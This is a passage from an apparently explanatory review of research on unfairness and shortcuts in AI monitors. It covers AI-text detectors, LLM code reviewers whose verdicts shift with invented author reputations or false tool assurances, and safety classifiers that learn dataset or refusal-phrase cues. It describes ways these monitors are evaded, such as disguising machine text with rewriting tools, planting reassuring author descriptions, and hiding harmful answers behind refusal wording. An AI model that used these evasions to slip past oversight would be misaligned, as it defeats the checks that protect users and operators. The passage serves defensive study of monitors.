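| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% |

According to Epoch AI, GPTZero still uses perplexity, along with how much it varies within a text. Pangram is a trained classifier that doesn't use perplexity, and its makers say that repeated training on difficult human texts brings false positives close to zero. So a detector can use perplexity and still avoid false accusations, as long as it doesn't treat low perplexity as sufficient evidence.

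Epoch AI's sample had no group of second-language writers, and its five passages from each author are not independent tests. If a detector wrongly flagged one writer in 50, a sample of 99 authors would have about a one-in-seven chance of including none of them. The admissions essays partly fill this gap. The same detector did not flag second-language writers' older essays, but it flagged a majority of applicants in 2025.

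The worst part of the 2023 problem seems to be fixed in the best commercial detectors, at least for capable writers and texts of a few hundred words. The fix held for plain text from early-2026 models, but companies have released stronger models since. There is much less evidence about beginners, short answers and cheaper detectors.

Smirnov's tests on open detectors suggest that detectors will have trouble whenever a new model appears. The part of the score that still worked on text from unfamiliar models mostly measured how typical the wording was, and that same part produced false positives on polished human prose. To catch 90% of text from unfamiliar models, one detector had to flag 69% of formal human writing from sources outside its training data. Essays by non-native speakers were easier to protect. At the same catch rate, two other detectors could keep their false positive rate for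 these essays to 13% or less, though 13% still means wrongly flagging about one essay in eight.

Smirnov calls this trade-off structural, and none of the 56 detectors in the study was both fair to formal writers and good at detecting text from unfamiliar models. Pangram and GPTZero did well on both in Epoch AI's test, which included scientific writing. But their makers may already have trained them on text from those models or similar ones. If so, the detectors will keep doing well on both only as long as their makers keep retraining them.

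### Edited text

Many second-language writers have a person or software correct their English. In Smirnov's tests, minimal grammar corrections raised the machine score of a non-native essay by 0.15 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, about three times as much as for fluent native writing. Park and colleagues found that professional human editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate from 25.2% to 31.6% but lowered that of another detector, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6%, so a writer who pays for editing can't know whether it will raise or lower the score.

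Editing a text with AI makes detectors more likely to flag it. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts. Neither flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After a language model refined their wording, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. For refined abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80% and 49%.

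Karr and colleagues treat these flags as a risk of punishing honest writers, but their instructions let the model rewrite freely, not only correct grammar. GPTZero's "AI written" category includes human text that an AI has rewritten, so many of these flags are correct by that definition, although a detector can't determine from the wording whose ideas a text contains. Whether the writer did anything wrong depends on the rules. The master's program in Isley and colleagues' study prohibited such help, while other institutions allow it.

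The detectors did far worse on text that had been deliberately disguised. When Karr and colleagues put the machine-written and machine-refined abstracts through a commercial rewriting tool, both detectors missed at least 96% of them. Among the recent abstracts, Pangram flagged 80% of those that a model had refined without disguise and 3.4% of the disguised ones. At those rates, a student who polishes their own work with AI would be about 24 times as likely to be flagged as one who has a machine write the text and then disguises it.

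## Author reputation in AI code review

An AI code reviewer is a language model that reads proposed changes to a program and flags security flaws. Unlike AI-text detectors, which have only the wording to go on, it often gets other information too, such as who wrote the change and whether it passed earlier checks. Chatbots answered the same request differently depending on who the user claimed to be, and a code reviewer could likewise judge the same code differently depending on its author. It would then have a lower threshold for some people's code than for others', as the monitor in the two-language example had for language B.

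### The same code under different authors

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, tested this by keeping the code fixed and changing only the text around it. They used 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions, each paired with a harmless version in which its developers had fixed the flaw. They also used 1,242 vulnerable samples in Java and 970 in Python. These have no harmless versions, so they can be used to measure how many flaws a model detects but not how many false alarms it raises.

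The test covered five open models (two Llama models, DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3 Coder Next and Mistral Small 3) and three commercial ones (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model reviewed the code with no author named and then with two pairs of invented authors. The first pair was a principal security engineer who had worked at Project Zero, Google's well-known vulnerability research team, and a newly hired graduate. The second was a long-time contributor with thousands of accepted patches that made the program faster, and a newcomer with no accepted patches and a record of inefficient code. Other prompts named no author and reworded the task, or included a statement that the code had passed or failed an earlier security check.

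The author descriptions had an average effect of 18.4%, earlier verdicts 23.5% and task wording 33.2%. These figures are the gap in detection rate between the reassuring and the alarming version, as a share of the model's detection rate with neither version. In percentage points, the average gaps for C and C++ were about 14, 16 and 22. The relative measure makes the effect look larger for models that flag little. Changing the described author from the security engineer to the graduate moved DeepSeek's detection rate by 17 points and Mistral's by 24, but the relative effect was 52% for DeepSeek and 29% for Mistral.

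The table gives the results for the security engineer ("senior") and the graduate ("junior") in C and C++. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of fixed functions that the model still flagged.

| Model | Detected: no author | Detected: senior | Detected: junior | FPR: no author | FPR: senior | FPR: junior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 | 91% | 84% | 97% | 91% | 83% | 96% |
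| Llama 3.3 | 52% | 38% | 56% | 49% | 34% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 33% | 19% | 36% | 28% | 17% | 33% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 39% | 45% | 66% | 38% | 42% | 65% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 82% | 64% | 88% | 83% | 64% | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 94% | 90% | 86% | 90% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% | 83% | 82% | 63% | 80% | 78% |

For Gemini, the detection rate was less than four points higher with the junior author.

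### Reputation moves the threshold

With the security-related pair of author descriptions, every model raised more false alarms under the description that led it to detect more flaws. Across all the author descriptions, task wordings and earlier verdicts, each one-point rise in the detection rate came with an average rise of 0.99 points in the false positive rate. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, stayed between 0.49 and 0.55 under every author description. Reputation therefore acted like a prior that shifts the threshold for flagging code, without making the models better at telling flawed code from sound code.

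If Mistral's scores follow bell curves with variance 1, replacing the senior author with the junior one lowers the threshold by 0.8 to 0.9 points. That is about as large as the shift in the two-language example, where the thresholds for languages A and B were 0.77 apart.

Trust in the senior author accounts for three-quarters of the gap between Mistral's detection rates for the two authors. Compared with a prompt that named no author, the detection rate fell by 17.5 points when the prompt named the security engineer and rose by only 6 when it named the graduate. Naming the engineer almost doubled the miss rate, from 18% to 36%.

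That pattern has exceptions. With the second pair of authors, Mistral's detection rate fell by 10 points for the established contributor and rose by 15 for the newcomer, so distrust had a larger effect than trust did. Qwen flagged more code when either security-related author was named than when no author was.

The second pair also gives the clearest evidence that the open models were using a spurious cue. A record of writing fast code is weak evidence about security, yet this pair shifted the five open models' results by 24 points on average, compared with 18 for the security-related pair. Llama 3.3 detected 39% of flaws in code attributed to the established contributor and 85% in code attributed to the newcomer. This pair barely affected the commercial models' results in C and C++.

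Author reputation mattered most when the code itself gave the least evidence of a flaw, as the threshold formula predicts. The average gap between authors was 17 points for flaws that a reviewer can find only by following values through the function, such as a possible division by zero. It was 8.6 points for flaws with a recognisable pattern, such as freeing the same memory twice.

### Opposite reactions in Claude and GPT

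Claude's detection rate was almost identical for the two security-related authors, at 83.2% and 82.5%, but its verdict changed on 27 of the vulnerable functions. It judged 12 of them safe only under the senior author and 15 only under the junior one. Shahriar and colleagues interpret this as two opposing effects that cancel out. The changes could also be due to chance, because a model whose answers vary a little from run to run would change its verdict about equally often in each direction.

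The Java samples are better evidence that Claude reacts to reputation. It detected 71% of their flaws when the code was attributed to the senior author and 61% when it was attributed to the junior one, a gap too large to be chance. In C and C++, naming either kind of author raised Claude's detection rate by about 10 points and its false positive rate by about 15.

GPT-5.2 reacted to the security expert in the opposite way, flagging 23 vulnerable functions only under the expert's name and 5 only under the graduate's. Its detection rate for the graduate was about the same as with no author, so the difference came from extra flags on the expert's code. Few of these flags came from finding the real flaw. In nine cases where GPT-5.2 flagged a function only under the expert's name, it identified the flaw twice, got it partly right twice and was clearly wrong five times.

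This reversal may not be stable. When Shahriar and colleagues repeated the test on a smaller sample, the confidence interval for the gap included zero, and the gap changed direction at a setting that makes answers less random. However, GPT's gap had the same direction in Java and Python. If the effect is real, it is unfair to the expert instead of the graduate, since GPT wrongly flagged 90% of the expert's fixed functions and 84% of the graduate's.

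### What precision near one half can show

The C and C++ set has equal numbers of vulnerable and fixed functions, so a reviewer that flagged code at random would have a precision of 0.5. The tested models did little better. With no author given, Mistral flagged 82% of the vulnerable functions and 83% of the fixed ones. Claude was among the best, flagging 73% and 63% respectively.

The models therefore had almost no skill on this task for a cue to damage. When a reviewer can't tell the two versions apart, anything that makes it flag more code will raise its detection and false positive rates equally. For the skilled monitor in the two-language example, by contrast, going from language A's threshold to language B's raises the detection rate by 29 points and the false positive rate by only about one. Shahriar and colleagues show that reputation changes how readily these models flag code, but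 a company can't use their figures to estimate how many false alarms to expect from a skilled reviewer.

The set-up probably made the models look worse than they are. They saw each function without the rest of the program, had to give a verdict without reasoning first, and could explain it in at most ten words. Models can do much better in other conditions. Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model from the same generation as the Claude tested here, found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox.

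Newer models have also replaced all eight, and more capable ones may rely less on reputation because they can extract more information from the code. The author descriptions had about six times as much relative effect on the open models as on the commercial ones, which is consistent with this explanation. But the two groups' developers also trained them differently, which could account for the gap.

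### Task wording and earlier verdicts

Task wording had the largest effect, and every model reacted to it in the expected direction. Instructions that emphasised the benefit of clearing safe code reduced detection by 25 points on average, while instructions that emphasised the harm of a missed flaw barely changed it. Some of this may be sensible, since a reviewer told that false alarms are harmful should flag less. But a 25-point drop is probably more than an operator would intend, which is a reason to remeasure a reviewer's error rates after any change to its instructions.

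An earlier verdict can also be real evidence, depending on how accurate the check was. Six of the eight models flagged more code when told it had failed a check. GPT's detection rate instead fell by 9 points when the prompt called the code vulnerable, as if it were discounting the claim.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) looked more closely at how models treat the output of analysis tools. They gave eleven model configurations, some released in mid-2026, notes on C and C++ functions from the same collection. Some notes were false assurances that a vulnerable function had the safety check it was missing. Others were false alarms that a fixed function was missing a check it had. For comparison, the models also got true notes about the same lines of code.

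False assurances lowered one DeepSeek model's detection of vulnerable functions to 64%, from 75% with true notes. Four of seven other models lost 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any configuration, and they raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy on fixed functions from 67% to 79%. The model typically looked for the supposedly missing check, found it and judged the function safe.

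The DeepSeek model disputed a false alarm in 80% of its answers but a false assurance in only 28%. When Liu and Gao told it to check each claim separately, it refuted about three-quarters of each kind. So it could usually have caught the false assurances, but it often didn't check them unless told to.

The threshold explanation can't fully account for this difference. If the notes had only changed how willing the models were to flag code, false alarms would have moved verdicts towards their claims about as much as false assurances did. The explanation fits reputation better, because a model can look for a missing check in the code but can't tell from the code whether the author deserves trust.

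Liu and Gao also tried to reduce this misplaced trust. Presenting assurances as unverified claims raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 64% to 82% on the functions they used to develop the method, but only from 38% to 45% on new ones, a gain that could be due to chance. Checking the claims in a separate step worked better. On 300 new pairs of functions, it raised accuracy from 54% to 66% when the assurances were false, although the gain for a second model was half as large and not statistically significant.

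### Misleading comments

Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, found that text around the code had much less influence. He wrote 100 short programs, each with one known flaw, and had eight models review each program without comments and with misleading ones. The five commercial models detected 89% to 96% of the flaws in the uncommented code, and the misleading comments made no significant difference to any of them. Claude Opus 4.6 changed its verdict on one of the 100 programs.

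Three things could explain the contrast with the author descriptions: a model can compare a comment's claims with the code, the flaws were easier to find, and the commercial models were good at finding them. The last two would matter because a score far above the threshold stays above it after a modest shift.

The evidence is weaker for the three open models, which detected only 53% to 72% of flaws in bare code. Llama 3.3, one of the models that reputation swayed most, missed 12 flaws with the comments present that it caught without them, and caught 11 that it otherwise missed. With that many changes in both directions, the test could have failed to detect a real loss of up to about 10 points.

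Thornton didn't measure false positives, so he couldn't have seen a shift that mainly affected harmless code. His scoring could also hide some misses, because it counted a flaw as detected if the answer contained an expected keyword, which a model might have repeated from a comment. He checked for this and found it in one of 14 answers.

### Should the reviewer know who wrote the code?

The simplest remedy is to withhold the author's identity. Shahriar and colleagues also showed that someone submitting vulnerable code can exploit these effects, and that telling models to ignore the surrounding text is not a reliable defence. Removing the text seems to work better. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos et al., 2026) found that withholding the submitter's text restored detection in all the relevant cases.

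Without such a measure, a company may not notice that reputation is swaying its reviewer. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six older models choose the better of two answers and explain the choice. The models tended to prefer answers labeled as written by an expert or an educated person, but they almost never mentioned the label in their explanations. Reviewing the same code under different names is therefore a better test than reading the reviewer's explanations.

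An AI reviewer that sees authors' names could also learn from past reviews to treat some demographic groups unfairly. *The Pushback Effects of Race, Ethnicity, Gender, and Age in Code Review* (Murphy-Hill and Cheng, 2022) found that human reviewers at Google gave authors different amounts of pushback depending on their demographic group.

The case against withholding an author's track record is that it is real evidence. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) cites research in which changes by less experienced authors were 1.5 to 24 times as likely to be vulnerable. The same research found that the most experienced authors wrote most of the vulnerable code, presumably because they wrote most of the code.

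Suppose experienced authors submit 9,500 of a project's 10,000 changes and 1% of those are vulnerable, while newcomers submit 500, of which 5% are vulnerable. Newcomers' changes are five times as likely to be vulnerable, but experienced authors account for 95 of the 120 vulnerable changes. A reviewer with Mistral's error rates would miss about 22 of the 120 if the changes were anonymous. If it treated experienced authors like the security engineer and newcomers like the graduate, it would miss about 37, of which 34 would be by experienced authors. It would also raise about 1,800 fewer false alarms, but only because it flagged less code overall, both safe and vulnerable.

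If the fivefold difference is reliable, a skilled reviewer could use it to catch more flaws for the same number of false alarms. The research on ordinary bugs is less clear. *On Relating Technical, Social Factors, and the Introduction of Bugs* (2018) describes two earlier studies in which experienced developers were less likely to introduce bugs and two in which they were more likely to, possibly because projects give their hardest work to their best people. *Influence of Technical and Social Factors for Introducing Bugs* (2018) found that in most projects, developers who had been active on more days had a lower share of buggy changes.

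Acceptance records may contain reviewers' bias. *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding* (2026) compared 1,719 people who program with AI agents. Proposals from the less experienced developers drew 4.5 times as many review comments, and projects accepted them 31% less often. These proposals were also larger, so they may have needed more work. But if reviewers could see who had submitted them, some of the difference may reflect the submitters' reputations rather than their code. In that case, a monitor that learned from acceptance rates would repeat the bias.

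Shahriar and colleagues argue that the models in their own test were biased rather than making sensible use of a track record, but neither of their two reasons is conclusive. The first is that false positives rose for junior authors, although looking harder at harmless code should not turn up flaws. The second is that the models missed flaws under a senior author's name that they had caught without it, although the name does not remove the flaws. A monitor that applied Bayes' rule perfectly would show both effects whenever its prior changed. The models' large response to a reputation for fast code is harder to defend as sensible use of a track record.

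Human reviewers can often work out who wrote a change even when the author's name is hidden. Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues, in *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*, hid authors' names in 5,217 reviews at Google. Reviewers guessed the author correctly in 77% of ordinary reviews, which mostly involve close colleagues, but in only 5% of reviews by randomly assigned specialists in a programming language. An AI reviewer is probably more like the specialists, unless it can look up the change in the project's history.

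The Google team recommends revealing the author straight after the review, with a way for reviewers to find out sooner if necessary. *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review* (Shah, 2023) describes a computer science conference that revealed authors' names to reviewers after they submitted their first reviews, then let them revise those reviews. This preserves an independent first judgement, but the name can still sway the final one. In Liu and Gao's development tests, having the model judge the code before seeing any notes made true notes more useful but gave little protection against false assurances.

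Reviewers can lose more when an author's explanations are hidden than when the author's name is, because explanations can contain information that the code doesn't. Thornton argues against removing comments, citing one model whose detection rate fell from 93% to 89% without them. This is weak evidence, since he had treated the same four-point difference as statistically insignificant in his main comparison, and two other models improved by about three and four points when comments were removed. Shahriar and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, a compromise in which the reviewer first judges security without the author's description, then uses the description to check whether the code does what the author intended.

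A project can also use track records only to add scrutiny. *Predicting Likely-Vulnerable Code Changes* (Yim, 2024) describes a Google classifier for Android code that includes engineers' past records among its inputs. The classifier sends changes it rates as risky for an extra security review, and all other changes still get the ordinary review. A good record therefore never exempts anyone from review, although harmless newcomers may face more of the extra checks than harmless veterans. In a test on about six years of data, the classifier identified roughly 80% of the changes that introduced vulnerabilities, and about 98% of its flags were correct.

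## Shortcuts learned from the training data of safety classifiers

The code reviewers were influenced by text that accompanied the code. Monitors can also learn cues from their training data. To train a classifier that detects attacks on language models, developers usually combine public collections of attacks with public collections of ordinary text. Each collection has its own format and style, and many contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a classifier can score well by recognising which collection a text came from.

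### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this inflates test results, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts ranged from plain requests for harmful content to instructions hidden in emails that an AI agent reads. Simple classifiers had to separate malicious from harmless prompts using the internal activity of a language model as it read them.

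The standard test mixes all the datasets, trains the classifier on four-fifths of the prompts and tests it on the rest, so the classifier has already seen other prompts from every dataset it is tested on. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains the classifier on all the datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset.

| Language model read by the classifier | AUC, standard test | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out |
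| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Classifiers make more false positives and miss more attacks when they are tested on a dataset that was left out of their training data. With Llama, the false positive rate on ordinary business emails from Enron was 0.8% when the training data included other Enron emails and 17.4% when it didn't. This is probably because most of the emails left in the training data contained attacks, so the classifier learned to treat the email format itself as a sign of an attack. When Fomin instead left out a large set of malicious emails, the classifier missed 29% of them.

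Fomin looked for the cues with a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. A feature counted as a shortcut if leaving out some dataset at least halved its weight in the classifier. By that measure, 14 of the 50 strongest features in Llama (28%) and 22 of the 50 strongest in Gemma (44%) were shortcuts. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and other reasonable choices give shares from 14% to 56%. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were also much more active on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so a developer who checked only for that difference would have mistaken them for real signs of an attack.

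Switching off the 14 shortcuts changed Llama's AUC by only 0.1 points on a 100-point scale, because other features carried much the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the drop in accuracy.

### Why deleting the cue moved the errors

A more thorough approach is to delete everything that identifies a dataset. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, found the 16 directions in Llama's internal activity that this classifier relied on most, and removed them before training the safety classifier.

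Accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points overall. It rose by 21.4 points on the malicious emails and fell by 34.4 points on a set of attacks hidden in the output of software tools. Given the sizes of the datasets, these changes amount to about 2,100 fewer errors on the emails, 360 more on the tool attacks and 3,600 more on the other datasets. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference.

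The probable explanation is that the same directions carry both information that identifies the dataset and real evidence the classifier needs. About 9% of the safety classifier's weight vector, measured by length, lay within the 16 directions, compared with 0.4% for random directions. For example, the format of a tool's output may identify a dataset, but it may also help a classifier detect an instruction in a place where only data belongs. Deleting the direction that represents this format removes a misleading cue for some prompts and real evidence for others.

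Six other standard remedies changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.7 points. One of them, the adversarial method that had reduced false positives on African American English, raised accuracy by 0.4 points but gave unstable results. Giving small datasets more weight slightly lowered accuracy, perhaps because weighting can't add harmless emails to a training set that has hardly any. Fomin didn't test adaptive attackers, and warns that a classifier that does well on datasets left out of training may still be easy to evade.

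### Refusal phrases in the training data of guard models

Guard models that check a chatbot's answers learn from answers labeled harmful or harmless. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) audited two widely used training sets, WildGuardMix and GR-Train. In WildGuardMix, 10,651 of the 21,286 answers to harmful requests were refusals, and every refusal was labeled harmless. In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labeled harmful.

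This imbalance probably comes from how developers collect answers. They often get harmless answers from models with safety training, which tend to refuse harmful requests, and harmful answers from models without it. The imbalance remains even if every label is correct.

In GR-Train, the odds that an answer with a refusal is harmful are about 1 to 172, so training gives refusal wording a large negative weight, much as it gave writing in language B a positive one. WildGuardMix has no harmful answers that contain a refusal, so a larger negative weight always reduces the training error a little further. A guard that has learned this rule can pass a harmful answer because it contains refusal wording.

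Feng and colleagues found the effect in guards from several developers, most strongly in those trained on the two audited sets. Two guards trained on a third set, Aegis 2.0, reacted barely more to refusal phrases than to neutral sentences. Aegis 2.0's developers had added 5,200 safe answers that went beyond refusing by explaining a risk, offering other help or changing the subject. These answers may explain the weaker reaction, but the comparison wasn't controlled because the guards also differed in other ways.

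The team also repaired seven guards without retraining them, by finding the internal components most responsible for the shortcut (0.7% to 8.6% of the total) and switching them off. This removed about four-fifths of the failures on the main test. They report that ordinary performance held up, with the average F1 score going from 75.3 to 75.0. But the guards also caught more harmful answers (76.7%, up from 71.6%), so false positives must have risen for F1 to stay flat. The published scores imply that the average false positive rate rose from about 3.7% to 5.7%. The repair therefore seems to have made the guards stricter overall as well as less reliant on the shortcut. The test used a fixed list of phrases and did not include an attacker who could adapt to the repaired guard.

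### Matched pairs

Both problems come from missing counterexamples. Matched pairs supply them by giving each harmful request a harmless counterpart that shares its topic and much of its vocabulary but has a different intent. For example, a request for help with arson might be paired with a question about how investigators examine a fire. Words such as "accelerant" then appear in both harmful and harmless requests, so they no longer predict the label.

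The training data for *HaloGuard 1.0* includes 155,769 of these harmless counterparts and covers 2,940 narrow topics. Across seven benchmarks, the smaller of its two models has an average false positive rate of 4.3% and a miss rate of 9.5%. Its average F1 is 90.9, against 87.0 for the best of the other guards. The developers didn't train a version without the pairs, so it's unknown how much the pairs contributed to these results. The effect of model size is also unclear, because the paper gives the larger model's error rates as 4.7% and 7.7% in one place and 3.5% and 9.6% in another.

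The paper also describes a weekly contest in which people attack the guard and the developers retrain it on the attacks that succeed. This would be a good test of the guard against attackers who adapt, but the paper includes no results from it.

Liu and colleagues isolated the effect of the pairs, though in a chatbot's own refusals rather than in a separate monitor. They identified the words that most influenced a refusal and had a language model write harmless requests containing them. Adding these requests to the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model reduced its refusals of harmless questions on sensitive-sounding subjects from 70% to 31%. However, its failure rate on harmful requests rose about fourfold, from 0.7% to 2.9%, which a developer with many malicious users might not accept.

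### Weighting the worst-served group

Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a model can have a high error on a small group without raising the average much. Worst-group training instead concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest error.

Kim and colleagues tried this on a filter for image prompts, using twelve groups made up of harmful and harmless prompts in each of six varieties of English. The method also shows the classifier equal numbers of examples from every group, and when they tested that change alone, it accounted for most of the gain. A developer can therefore get most of the benefit by changing how examples are sampled, but still needs to know which dialect each example is in and have at least a few examples of each. The groups cover both false positives and misses, but the experiment did not include an attacker who adapted to the filter.

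If nobody has labelled the groups, a developer can use a rougher substitute for the labels. Li and colleagues compared several substitutes on the task of detecting toxicity in a large collection of online comments.

| Training method | Accuracy overall | Accuracy in the worst-served group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 90.6% | 53.3% |
| Second round with extra weight on the first round's errors | 89.2% | 55.6% |
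| Equal sampling of toxic and harmless comments | 90.1% | 58.1% |
| Generative classifier | 79.8% | 61.4% |

Equal sampling lowers overall accuracy by half a point but raises it by almost five points for the group with the lowest accuracy. The classifier still misclassifies about two in five of that group's comments. Accuracy counts false positives and misses together, so these results could mean too much censorship of a group, too little protection, or both.

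### Classifiers that model each class of text

The last row of the table shows the generative classifier that Li and colleagues propose. An ordinary classifier learns to predict a label directly from the text and can rely on the first cue that works. A generative classifier learns what toxic and harmless comments each look like, word by word. To judge a new comment, it calculates how probable the text would be under each label and applies Bayes' rule. It has to model the whole text to do this well, so it can't learn only the cue.

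The method has the best worst-group accuracy in the table, but its overall error rate is 20.2%, more than double the 9.4% of ordinary training. But on three of the four image collections they tested, it improved accuracy both in ordinary conditions and when the cue became unreliable. They didn't test it against an adapting attacker, although they cite other work in which generative classifiers resisted attacks better.

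Even a perfect generative classifier would keep an accurate base-rate stereotype. In the two-language example, 53% of attacks are in language B but only 10% of harmless messages are. A model of each class would learn those shares and so reproduce the same tenfold difference in prior odds between B and A. The method helps when a classifier relies on a cue and neglects the content, but not when the cue is informative and attackers can drop it.

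### A separate threshold for each language

The remaining remedy keeps the classifier unchanged but changes when the system acts on its output. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (Vangala and Navya, 2026) studies a system that lists every label it can't rule out for a text. If only one label remains, the system applies it. Otherwise it passes the text to a person. Vangala and Navya set the threshold for ruling out a label so that the list should contain the right label 90% of the time.

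With one threshold for 16 languages, news articles met the target on average, at 90.2%, but Somali articles reached only 77.5%. With a separate threshold for each language, every language reached between 89.1% and 91.0%. Reducing the errors in Somali meant more work for reviewers, as the share of Somali articles that needed a person rose from 9.5% to 42.9%. In a second test, on tweets, the system had to send about 85% of those in Amharic and Xitsonga to reviewers to meet the target.

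Thresholds set on English also transfer poorly to other languages. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) finds that a threshold set on US English had a margin of only about one point of accuracy, while one model lost up to 40 points in Amharic. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) reports that users of less-resourced languages get less reliable decisions without any warning.

Vangala and Navya estimate that 100 to 200 labelled texts per language are enough. This probably doesn't apply to monitors, because their tasks were classifying news topics and tweet sentiment, where every label is fairly common. Attacks are so rare that a random sample of 200 messages might well contain none.

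They also did not test an attacker. Their guarantee holds only if new texts resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and an attacker who adapts deliberately makes new texts differ. The guarantee can also fail without any hostile intent. When they set thresholds on one official sample of tweets and tested on another, the figure for Moroccan Arabic fell to 79.8%.

### When resistance to attack widens the gap

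The usual way to prepare a classifier for attackers is adversarial training, which adds examples of attacks to the training data. Developers need to keep updating these examples as the classifier changes. In a test with a simple classifier, *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) compared training on a fixed set of attacks with training on new attacks generated against the classifier's current version. Against the strongest new attacks, the classifier trained on the fixed set failed 46.8% of the time, while the one trained on updated attacks failed 2.4% of the time.

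The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) warns, without giving figures, that adversarial training can widen gaps between groups, because a model may learn to defend against features that appear more often in some groups' text. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) finds that toxicity classifiers already perform unequally across groups under attack. Switching off the component most exploited by attacks restored 10 to 100 points of accuracy, depending on which demographic group the text was about. A recovery of exactly 100 points suggests that some groups had very few examples, so the range may exaggerate the inequality.

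The development of *HaloGuard 1.0* provides the clearest case of a defence that widened a gap. In early tests, the guard missed many more harmful requests in other languages than in English. An early design added translations of the harmful examples but not of the harmless ones. The guard then learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger, and it flagged a Chinese sentence about nice weather as harmful with near-total confidence.

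The developers responded by translating both sides of each pair. The smaller model's results on a multilingual benchmark show how much this helped.

| Language group | Harmful share of training examples | False positive rate | Miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 45.4% | 22.1% | 0.3% |
| European | 26.7% | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 25.4% | 22.5% | 1.4% |
| Arabic script | 27.7% | 22.9% | 2.0% |
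| Indic | 28.7% | 68.5% | 5.8% |
| Southeast Asian | 30.1% | 62.7% | 8.7% |

Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic now do about as well as English on false positives, and the guard misses few harmful requests in them. So balanced data can improve security and fairness together. The last two groups still have about three times the false positive rate of English and also the most misses. (The paper's overall averages match a benchmark with only one language from each of these groups, Hindi and Thai, so the two rows probably say little about the others.)

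The paper attributes the false positives in these two groups to their small share of harmful training examples, but the table contradicts this, since three other groups have even smaller shares and far fewer false positives. A guard that had learned the shares of harmful examples as priors would also flag Hindi less readily than English. The cause is more likely something else, such as worse translations or an underlying model that is weaker in those languages.

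Liu and colleagues provide the best evidence that one method can both reduce false alarms and strengthen a system against attackers who adapt. They tested their full method, which combines the harmless requests with training against formatting cues, on three automated attacks that keep searching for wording that works. The version trained by reinforcement learning blocked 97.7% of these attacks, up from 92.7% with standard training, and refused far fewer harmless questions. A version trained only on example answers blocked 91.7%, up from 82.7%, but it blocked fewer jailbreak attempts from a fixed collection, down from 84.8% to 76.0%. They didn't break down false refusals by dialect or language, so the improvement may not have reached every group equally.
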